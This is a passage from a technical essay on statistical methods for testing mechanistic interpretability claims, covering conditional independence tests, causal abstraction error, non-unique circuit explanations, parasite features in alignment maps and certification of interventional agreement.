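*Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Peters and colleagues, 2012) avoids grouping by using regression to remove the effect of the fixed quantity. To test whether h and m are independent given W, the features of a prompt, the researcher proceeds as follows.

1. Compute three centred tables of similarities between prompts: K̃ for the complement's score together with the features, L̃ for the network's score, and F̃ for the features alone.
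2. Compute R = ε(F̃ + εI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Multiplying a list of n values by R subtracts what a regression on the features predicts for each one, and leaves the residuals.
3. Apply R to both sides of the other two tables, which gives RK̃R and RL̃R. These describe how alike two prompts are in whatever the features don't explain.
4. Compute the statistic T = (1/n) tr(RK̃R · RL̃R), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Apart from a factor of n, this is HSIC for the residuals.
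5. Compare T with its distribution under the null hypothesis. In large samples this is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, with weights that the researcher estimates from the tables.

If ε is very large, the regression removes almost nothing and the test becomes the unconditional one. If ε is close to zero and every prompt has different features, the regression fits each score perfectly and leaves no residuals to compare.

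A simpler method would be to regress the two scores on W and run HSIC on the residuals. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) gives an example of how this can fail. Suppose the scores are h = W × A and m = W × B, where W, A and B are independent standard normal variables. Both scores average zero at every value of W, but they vary more as W moves away from zero. Given W, they are independent. The regressions predict zero everywhere, so the residuals are the scores themselves. These tend to be large on the same prompts, and their squares have a correlation of 0.25. With enough prompts, HSIC will detect this dependence and wrongly reject conditional independence.

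Zhang and colleagues' test avoids this error because it removes the effect of W from a large family of functions of the scores, including their squares. The regressions still have to be accurate, which is hard to guarantee.

### Why no conditional test is safe for every distribution

Shah and Peters proved that this difficulty affects every test of whether two quantities are independent given a third, continuous quantity, at any sample size. If such a test wrongly rejects with probability at most α for every conditionally independent distribution with a joint density, then it also rejects with probability at most α for every distribution that is not conditionally independent. At α = 0.05, the test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

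As a sketch of the argument, suppose h and m are dependent given W, and suppose we alter W from its hundredth decimal place onwards so that the later digits encode h. The altered W determines h exactly, so m adds no information about h, and conditional independence holds. But the altered data look the same as the original. There are infinitely many ways to encode h, so a test can't check for all of them, and any test that rejects conditional independence for the original data must also wrongly reject it for some of the altered data.

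The result is surprising because it holds even for some dependent distributions that are far from every conditionally independent one. Shah and Peters give an example that differs from each conditionally independent distribution by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. A valid test has no power against it because a mixture of many conditionally independent distributions can closely approximate it. Tests of unconditional independence avoid this problem because shuffling controls their error rate for any distribution.

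Conditional tests therefore require assumptions about the data. Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. The researcher predicts h from W and m from W with any regression method, multiplies the two residuals for each prompt, and tests whether the mean product is zero. The error rate is approximately right in large samples if the product of the regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. With 200 prompts, 1/n is 0.005, so as a rough guide two equally accurate regressions should each have a mean squared error well below 0.07. The test handles the example with erratic scores correctly, since those residuals are uncorrelated, but it can miss dependence that leaves the residuals uncorrelated.

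The theorem doesn't apply if the fixed quantity takes only a few values, which is why shuffling within templates is safe. It also doesn't apply if the researcher knows the distribution of one score given the fixed quantity. In principle, a researcher who generates the prompts can sample from that distribution. For each original prompt, they generate a new one with the same features, run the complement on it, and substitute the new score for the old one. Repeating this many times gives the values HSIC would take if h depended only on the features and chance. The method requires extra runs of the network but no regression.

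The theorem does not strictly cover features computed from prompts, because text is discrete. But if nearly every prompt has its own value of W, the researcher faces the same practical difficulty as with a continuous variable.

### A network has no randomness of its own

These tests come from fields where outcomes vary for unknown reasons. A network's score on a given prompt usually doesn't vary, which changes what the tests can establish.

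The error d(x) is computed from x, so it is independent of x only if it is the same for every x, which a researcher could check by looking at its standard deviation. Similarly, the output is independent of the input given the simpler model's variables only if those variables determine the output exactly. Any remaining variation in the output, however small, is a dependence on the input that a sensitive enough test will detect with enough data.

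Suppose the simpler model leaves out a feature of the prompt that accounts for 1% of the variance in the network's score. An ordinary correlation test at α = 0.05 would detect it about 17% of the time with 100 prompts, 80% of the time with about 780, and almost always with 10,000, even though the simpler model is equally good in each case. Tests for a mean difference of exactly zero have the same problem.

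Conditioning on more features creates the opposite problem for the complement's score. If the whole prompt is fixed, h(x) and m(x) are constants, so they are independent even if the complement is a perfect copy of the network. The test result therefore depends on how much of the prompt researchers hold fixed, so they should choose which features to condition on before looking at the scores.

Determinism also causes problems for inferring causal structure from data. In Asiaee's small network with hidden layers H1 and H2, fixing the input X also fixes H1 and the output Y, so H1 and Y are independent given X even though H1 causes Y. Researchers who infer causal structure from data usually assume that such independence doesn't occur. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between circuits, lists this problem among the limitations of standard causal models. For handling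 deterministic systems, it suggests factored space models, a 2024 framework that defines independence in terms of underlying components.

In practice, a researcher can test whether the simpler model's variables miss less than a chosen margin, δ, rather than whether they miss nothing. One way is to draw pairs of prompts on which those variables have the same values and measure how far apart the network's scores are. On the Mary-and-John task, the two prompts in a pair might have the same names in the same order but different places and objects. Suppose the scores in 200 such pairs differ by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the mean difference is 0.4 + 1.65 × 0.3/√200, or about 0.43. This is below a margin of δ = 0.5, so the model passes, although a test for exact independence would have rejected it.

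### Setting the omitted parts at random

A researcher can also intervene on the network directly. Leaving components out of a simplified model implies that they don't matter, so setting them to random values should not change the network's output.

This avoids both earlier difficulties. The omitted components now vary while the prompt stays fixed, so a test can detect their effect even though the network is deterministic. The researcher also chooses the distribution of the random values, which is one of the conditions under which a valid test can have real power.

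Intervening can reveal connections that never show up in ordinary use. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built a small example with a hidden path. The explanation is that an input x sets a variable M, which sets the output y. Two further variables, a and b, supposedly do nothing. In the faulty system, the output is actually

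y = M OR (a XOR b),

where a XOR b is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. The hidden path stays inactive on ordinary inputs, so y always equals M and no test based on ordinary runs can find the fault. Ablating a and b by setting both to zero doesn't reveal it either, because 0 XOR 0 is 0. If the researcher sets a and b independently at random, they differ half of the time. The output then changes whenever M is 0, which is a quarter of all runs if x is 0 or 1 equally often. Eleven runs are enough to see at least one change with 95% probability.

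For a circuit, this experiment is a form of the equivalence test. It replaces everything outside the circuit with new random values on each run and compares the result with the intact network, which gives d(x) again. A fixed ablation can miss interactions between omitted components that a varying one would find.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues combine random settings of the omitted variables with the consistency condition for causal abstraction. In the earlier notation, that condition is τ(N(i)) = A(ω(i)), where i is an intervention on the network, ω translates interventions and τ translates states. The Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) is the average amount by which the condition fails:

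CAE = E[D(A(ω(i)), τ(N(i)))].

D is a distance, such as the squared difference, and the average is over randomly chosen interventions and any randomness in the system. One version samples interventions on the detailed system and translates them into interventions on the simpler model. The other samples an intervention on the simpler model, then picks a random matching intervention on the detailed system. Both averages are zero for a perfect abstraction, but they may differ for an imperfect one because they sample different states.

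Some of the sampled interventions also overwrite the variables that the alignment map leaves out. These changes have no counterpart in the simpler model, so any resulting shift in the translated state adds to the error. If D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, and the researcher sets x, a and b at random on each run, the CAE of the faulty system with the hidden path is 0.25. It would be zero if the researcher did not randomize a and b.

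CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, unlike interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues average over interventions, while some earlier measures used the worst case. An average is easier to estimate from a sample, but a rare failure barely affects it.

Some variables with no counterpart in the algorithm cannot count as omitted. In the toy network for matching shapes, the second hidden layer has no counterpart but carries the result to the output, so overwriting it at random would make a correct explanation look wrong. Méloux and colleagues therefore let the researcher exempt some variables from the test by declaring them internal. This is necessary, but it could also hide a component that ought to be tested, so the researcher should justify each exemption.

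### Ten systems with known explanations

Méloux and colleagues tested CAE and over thirty other metrics on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are known. The systems are a gas, a population of predators and prey, heat flow in one and in two dimensions, a magnet, a network of genes in a fly embryo, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer compiled by Tracr. They also made faulty versions for each system, such as a version of the transformer's explanation that ranks numbers in reverse order and a version of the processor with a bit stuck at zero.

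The metrics fall into four families, which compare outputs on ordinary inputs, how outputs respond to changes in the inputs, the information in internal states, and the effects of interventions. After rescaling, a metric had to give at most 0.10 to a correct explanation and at least 0.15 to a faulty one. Only metrics based on interventions separated the two reliably. Méloux and colleagues chose these thresholds after seeing the scores, so the classification rates may be somewhat inflated.

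Six smaller experiments show more clearly what each metric can detect. In each, a faulty explanation agrees with the system on ordinary inputs. The table shows whether each metric gave significantly different scores to the faulty and correct explanations over 100 runs.

| Fault | Interchange intervention accuracy | CAE without omitted variables | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted resource affects the prey population | missed | missed | detected |
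| Omitted variables form a hidden XOR path | missed | missed | detected |
| An intermediate variable is wrong, but a later step compensates | missed | detected | detected |
| The explanation adds a causal step that doesn't exist | detected | detected | detected |
| A rule is wrong only for states that never occur naturally | detected | detected | detected |
| The explanation leaves out a real causal step | missed | detected | detected |

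In the compensating-error example, the system doubles x to get M, then adds 3 to get the output. The faulty explanation triples x, then takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. Both give 2x + 3, so a metric based only on ordinary outputs can't distinguish them. CAE also checks M, where the explanation is wrong.

CAE also increases gradually as an explanation gets worse. Méloux and colleagues simulated a gas of 128 particles and compared it with the ideal gas law, which ignores forces between particles. The error was 0.02 at low density and rose steadily as they compressed the gas and the forces became important. The error of the van der Waals equation, which allows for these forces, stayed below 0.05 for longer, but both laws failed at high densities.

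In the experiment with states that never occur naturally, overwriting omitted variables sometimes pushed the correctly explained system into those states. This raised the correct explanation's error and made the faulty explanation harder to distinguish from it.

The benchmark provides less evidence about CAE's test of omitted variables than the number of systems suggests. According to one appendix, only the logic circuit and the gene network have omitted variables, but according to another, the logic circuit has none. The main evidence is therefore the hidden resource and the XOR path. The compiled transformer, the only neural network in the benchmark, has no omitted variables, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the test works on neural networks.

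### What thirty interventions can establish

In most of the systems, CAE estimates stabilized within about 30 sampled interventions, and the power to distinguish faulty explanations from correct ones was close to 100% by then. The gas needed more interventions because its simulations are noisier.

To measure this power, Méloux and colleagues computed each score 100 times for a correct explanation and 100 times for a faulty one, then compared the two sets. Each score used 30 interventions, so the whole comparison used far more. A researcher with a new network also has no correct explanation to compare against, so they have to judge the error on its own. Even if 30 interventions produce no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be nearly 10%, which may be too high for the claim in question.

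The number of interventions needed to detect a faulty explanation depends mainly on how often the explanation is wrong. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence and tested an explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ in a sequence of length ℓ. Detecting the fault 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions, in line with their calculation, and the size of the transformer had no further effect. By the same reasoning, a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 interventions would require about 3,000 interventions.

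CAE is an average, so a researcher can put a confidence interval around it. If D lies between 0 and 1, the confidence sequences that Asiaee used for disagreement rates apply directly, and the researcher can use them to test whether CAE is below a margin δ.

### Tests that researchers have run on networks

Shi and colleagues ran a significance test of independence on six circuits, but the test was unconditional. Méloux and colleagues included an HSIC measure in their benchmark and applied it to the explanation's errors and its predictions, using the predictions in place of the input. They treated the result as a score between 0 and 1 rather than as a significance test. The score is one of the metrics that compare outputs on ordinary inputs, none of which detected all six faults. If an explanation predicts every output on ordinary inputs correctly, there are no errors for HSIC to analyse. Zhang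 and colleagues designed their conditional test to infer causal graphs from data, not to judge circuits.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* compares subcircuits of a toy four-input network by intervening on activations. Several subcircuits had perfect scores when the activations inside them were replaced. When the activations outside them were replaced instead, one subcircuit did best, both at keeping the right output when the rest of the network was corrupted and at leaving the rest unable to restore that output. But versions of that subcircuit with different edges all had the same scores, so the comparison did not distinguish between them.

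A conditional version of Shi and colleagues' test would be easy to try on the greater-than task. A researcher could generate many prompts for each starting year, score the network and the complement on all of them, and shuffle the scores only within each year. If the dependence disappeared, and the groups were large enough to reveal it, the original failure would probably be due to differences in difficulty between years. If the dependence remained, the complement would carry information about the network's success that the starting year doesn't explain.

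## What a passed test does not establish

Equivalence and independence tests measure behaviour, either on ordinary inputs or under interventions. Researchers usually want to conclude that the circuit or algorithm is the mechanism the network uses, which is a stronger claim. A circuit could match its network within a small margin δ, leave a complement that carries no information about the network's score, and still be only one of many circuits that would pass the same tests.

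### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They applied the statistical term "identifiable" to explanations; in statistics, a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one.

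Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the same answers as the whole network on all the validation data. An equivalence test on those answers could not distinguish between these 85 subnetworks.

They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A neuron counts as a gate if some cut-off divides its activations into 0s and 1s in a way that fits the gates feeding it. Often several cut-offs work. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only B is 1, 0.6 when only A is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. A cut-off of 0.2 makes the neuron an OR gate, 0.5 makes it a copy of A, and 0.8 makes it an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the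 paper gives 25, but the larger figure agrees with the reported average.)

Starting from an algorithm didn't produce a unique answer either. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched the same network for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of each algorithm. They found 159 alignment maps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

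The number of explanations increased with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignment maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such map, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

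These counts overstate the number of rival mechanisms, because adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit often gives another perfect circuit. XOR also has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so it constrains an explanation much less than a language task would. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparser circuits still left more than one explanation. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

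They also discuss the pragmatic reply that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that does so. This is a reasonable use of an equivalence test, since it measures how well the explanation predicts behaviour under stated conditions. But passing the test doesn't justify saying that the network computes "A or B" on the way to its answer when another algorithm fits equally well.

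### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". For each model, the study ran a circuit-discovery algorithm three times on each of five sets of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed control. This gave 75 circuits.

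Circuits found for different word-frequency bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare words were larger. These differences do not establish that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism. Edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within a single band also produced different edges, so the circuit-finding algorithm seems to pick one of many workable subnetworks each time.

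The conclusion that the bands share a mechanism rests on finding no difference between them, so the sensitivity of the tests matters. The smallest accuracy advantage that the transfer test could detect with 80% power ranged from 0.013 to 0.026 across models. In a positive control, small transformers learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recite a memorised pairing after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these transformers used different components for the two rules, and the analysis used on the bands detected the difference. That analysis could still have missed specialisation at particular word positions or inside a single component.

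Keeping the chosen components' unlisted outgoing connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. So if a circuit passes an equivalence test only when those connections are kept, the pass doesn't establish that its listed edges are enough.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

If many circuits and algorithms fit a network, comparing one explanation of each of two networks may reveal little about whether the networks work alike. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method, Congruity, estimates this equivalence without needing an explicit description of either interpretation.

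In each round, the researcher makes a variant of both networks by altering components outside their circuits, which should leave the mechanism intact. They check whether the first network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant than to that of the second network, then make the same check starting from the second network. Two networks are close if a linear transformation of either one's activity predicts the other's with little error. Let s be the number of checks, over n rounds, in which a network was closer to its own variant. Then

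congruity = 1 - |s/n - 1|.

If the mechanisms clearly differ, each network is always closer to its own variant, so s = 2n and the congruity is 0. If the mechanisms are the same, a network should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s is about n and the congruity is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

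On the Mary-and-John task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one mechanism in GPT-2 small and medium and another across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva suggest that a researcher could therefore interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B. Two cross-family pairs were unexpectedly similar, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

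Sun and Toneva's null hypothesis is that the networks do not share an interpretation, so passing requires evidence of equivalence, as in two one-sided tests (TOST). But noisy variants can still make different mechanisms look the same. If altering the components outside the circuit scrambles a network's activity, the network's own variant may be no closer to it than the other network is, which raises the congruity. Their theoretical guarantee has an exception for this case.

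The method also requires knowing which components lie outside each circuit. For the Mary-and-John task, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from published work, so a mistake in those circuits would affect the comparison. Even if two networks share a mechanism, a wrong explanation of the smaller network is also wrong for the larger one.

### Alignment maps that do the algorithm's work

Interchange intervention accuracy depends on the alignment map, and researchers often search for a map that makes it high. The simplest maps match each variable of the algorithm to particular neurons. A rotation can match a variable to a direction across many neurons. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions relative to others, and a nonlinear map can bend them.

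Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrary nonlinear functions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result and extends the concern to much simpler maps. A transformer's hidden state usually contains enough information to recover the input. A flexible enough map can therefore calculate the algorithm's variable from that information and get a perfect score, even if the network never calculates the variable.

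Sutter and colleagues show that allowing only linear maps or rotations is not enough, because even these can join two unrelated directions in a network into what they call a parasite feature. One direction separates inputs by some property, and the other changes the output when someone intervenes on it.

Their example uses an absurd rule of grammar, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one. Suppose one direction in a layer records the subject's gender, and nothing later in the network uses that direction. Its value is -2 for "the man next to the counter" and 2 for "the woman next to the counter". A second direction controls the verb, which is "are" if the value along that direction is above 0 and "is" otherwise. That value is -1 for both phrases, so the network correctly continues both with "is".

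Now suppose the alignment map rotates the axes by 45 degrees and treats the diagonal as a single variable. The man's state is (-2, -1) and the woman's is (2, -1). Copying the diagonal variable from the woman's run into the man's moves his state by (2, 2), to (0, 1). The verb value is now positive, so the network outputs "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose it.

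If the gender values were -0.5 and 0.5, the same rotation would move the verb value only from -1 to -0.5, and the verb would stay singular. A linear map can stretch the gender difference enough to change the verb. Stretching also magnifies differences among sentences about the same gender, so those differences must be small enough not to change the verb. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists when the two groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

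A researcher could easily refute this particular invented rule by checking the network's ordinary outputs. When the base and source are the same sentence, the intervention changes nothing under any alignment map, so the network still outputs "is" after "the woman", where the rule requires "are".

Sutter and colleagues' arithmetic example is harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable for carrying the one. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 does not, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but Sutter and colleagues succeeded on held-out sums by adding a linear transformation of just two dimensions after the rotation.

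They moved the network's state to points across this two-dimensional plane and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the other. For a real feature, the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, each sentence already lay in the region that produces its verb form. Removing the suspect plane left the network's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact network and 99.12% ± 0.13 after removing random planes. The network can evidently add without the plane, although the slightly larger drop means it may use the plane somewhat. Other components may also compensate for the loss.

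Researchers had already disputed whether this kind of intervention is misleading. Makelov et al. argued that an intervention can create an illusion by using a direction the network ignores. Wu et al. replied that a real feature may lie partly along such a direction, so using it doesn't prove the explanation false. Sutter et al. make a different objection, that the network computes with the two directions independently. They concede that this independence is hard to define, and they give only sufficient conditions for it.

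The 2025 proof supports ruling out unrestricted nonlinear maps. The work on parasites supports also requiring that the direction separating the inputs be the one that changes the output in ordinary use. Restricting the maps could miss some information, however, because there is growing evidence that networks store some of it nonlinearly. The carry parasite also worked on sums that the search for the map had not used, so testing on new prompts is not enough to rule out parasites.

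### Good averages and bad inputs

Most of the tests so far concern an average over prompts or interventions, and rare failures barely affect that average. If a circuit matches its network exactly on 99% of prompts but scores 5 too low on the rest, the mean of d(x) is only -0.05.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst inputs instead. They tested the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits, replacing the ablated parts with values from other prompts. They measured disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the circuit and the network give every possible output the same probability and has no upper limit. The indirect-object and docstring circuits behaved very differently from their networks on some perfectly ordinary prompts from the original tasks.

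Later figures from *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* suggest that these two failures differ in kind. On 100 test prompts, the published indirect-object circuit chose the same answer as the intact network 99% of the time, while the docstring circuit did so only 34% of the time. An average would reveal the docstring circuit's problem but could easily hide the indirect-object circuit's. The failures may also follow a pattern. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and others in which circuits traced for single Mary-and-John prompts fell into recurring families.

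Testing on a random sample of prompts can put an upper bound on how often bad failures occur, but not on how bad the worst one is. Adding prompts to a sample can raise the largest observed error but never lower it, so worst-case figures for two circuits are comparable only if both come from the same set of prompts or an equally thorough search.

### Explaining fewer inputs more accurately

When a simpler model works for only some inputs, a researcher can limit the claim to those inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and asked what the network had computed by each layer. The candidate models included one in which a layer holds the sum of the first two numbers and one in which it holds only the third.

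In the early layers, the models with three separate numbers fitted well. By layer 11, only the model with the complete sum fitted well. In the layers between, accuracy changed gradually, and every partial model was wrong for some interventions. The complete-sum model had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial, because it would pass a test at any margin without showing how the network adds.

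Researchers can build combined models, in which different inputs follow different simple models and any input that none of them explains goes to the trivial one. A combined model's strength is the share of inputs it assigns to nontrivial models. To build one, the researcher chooses a minimum accuracy and tests each simple model on pairs of inputs. A greedy algorithm then assigns each model as many inputs as possible while meeting that minimum.

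On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single models covered at most half of the inputs at 100% accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the minimum accuracy to 80%, both single and combined models covered every input. A reported accuracy of 80% on all inputs may therefore hide a much clearer result for most of them.

The greedy algorithm picks inputs because a model fits them, so there may be no rule for assigning a new input to a group. It also averages accuracy only over swaps between inputs in the same group. If two models each explain a different 500 of 1,000 inputs, the average leaves out about half of all possible pairs. For tasks with too many inputs to list, a researcher would need a rule for assigning inputs to groups and a fresh sample to test it on.

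### When the ablation favours the worse circuit

Miller and other researchers showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score changes with the ablation method, which makes a single score hard to interpret. The ranking of circuits can also change with the method. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that a faithfulness score can favour the worse of two equal-sized circuits, and that how often this happens depends on the ablation.

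The study measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then checked on another 100 which circuit agreed more often with the intact network's answers, including its mistakes. For the greater-than task, it checked whether the predicted year was late enough. The circuits came from four discovery methods. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of edges from gradients, ACDC removes edges and measures the effect, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The results are for four tasks in pretrained language models, with replacement values taken from other prompts.

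| Discovery method | Pairs in which the score favoured the worse circuit | Average loss of agreement in those pairs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |

Most of these losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, and two equally good circuits will often differ by that much by chance, so some of the misrankings are probably noise.

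A separate experiment, which made circuits by swapping edges in and out of published ones, provides stronger evidence. With replacement values from other prompts, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs in the pretrained models involved a loss of at least five points. With zeros, 10,607 of 16,234 did. For the greater-than task, zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, against 4.4% for values from other prompts. But zeros did better than mean values when the study compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions, misranking 3.9% of pairs against 33.9%.

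The proposed explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the components the researcher keeps. One circuit may perform better on those unfamiliar inputs without being closer to what the network normally does. To test this, the study took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact network's signals at some of the ablated connections. For 96 of the pairs, restoring some of these signals reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts, and for 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The search made up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result would be more convincing if compared with how often the same search reverses correct rankings.

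KL divergence and agreement on answers can also conflict without any distortion from ablation. Suppose only two names are possible.

| | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "John" | KL divergence from the network | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | Mary |
| Circuit A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.02 | John |
| Circuit B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | Mary |

Circuit A's probabilities are far closer to the network's, but only circuit B gives the same answer as the network, "Mary". Circuit B also performs the task if "Mary" is the right name, but if the right name is "John", circuit A gets the right answer and circuit B reproduces the network's mistake. In an equivalence test on logit differences, d(x) would be -0.4 for circuit A and 2.7 for circuit B, so only circuit A's difference would fall within a margin of 0.5, whichever name is right.

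A researcher should therefore say whether a claim is about the network's probabilities, its answers or its success at the task, and choose a score and margin that fit the claim. This study also measured agreement on answers with the rest of the network outside each circuit ablated, so that agreement can't establish which circuit is the real mechanism.

### Certifying agreement on every permitted intervention

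Another approach allows for the possibility that several explanations may remain and tries to guarantee that their differences don't matter. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with all the candidate causal models that fit the observational data. Their procedure finds an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, performs it on the network, and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no permitted intervention up to a chosen cost could distinguish the remaining candidates.

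If the true model was among the original candidates, it must be among the survivors, because accurate measurements cannot contradict it. The survivors all agree with each other, so they also agree with the network on every permitted intervention, including those nobody performed. Asiaee's confidence sequences bound an average disagreement rate with high probability. The guarantee from elimination holds for every permitted intervention without exception, but it requires the true model to be among the candidates.

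Ordinary data can't guarantee that a model is accurate under interventions, however much of it there is. Suppose two candidate models fit all ordinary inputs but disagree on 40% of interventions. Any model the researcher reports must disagree with at least one of them on 20% or more of interventions.

Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images of three coloured digits. The first digit points to one of the other two, and the label depends on whether the digit it points to is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour.

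The researchers then audited 18 networks, using candidate models that differed in how they read shape and colour. For the networks that the candidates could describe, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, for colour changes up to a fixed size and a tolerance of δ = 0.05 in the output probability. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of those images, and all 1,728 certificates issued on them were correct.

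Three of the 18 networks violated the assumption that the true model is among the candidates. In every candidate, a certain internal unit carried information about the pointing digit, but these networks bypassed that unit. Because the candidates agreed about the unit, the procedure did not require testing it. When the permitted interventions included changes to that unit and the cost limit was higher, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate.

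The procedure itself does not reveal this kind of mistake, so Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend running a separate set of random interventions. Twenty such interventions exposed 69% of the false certificates.
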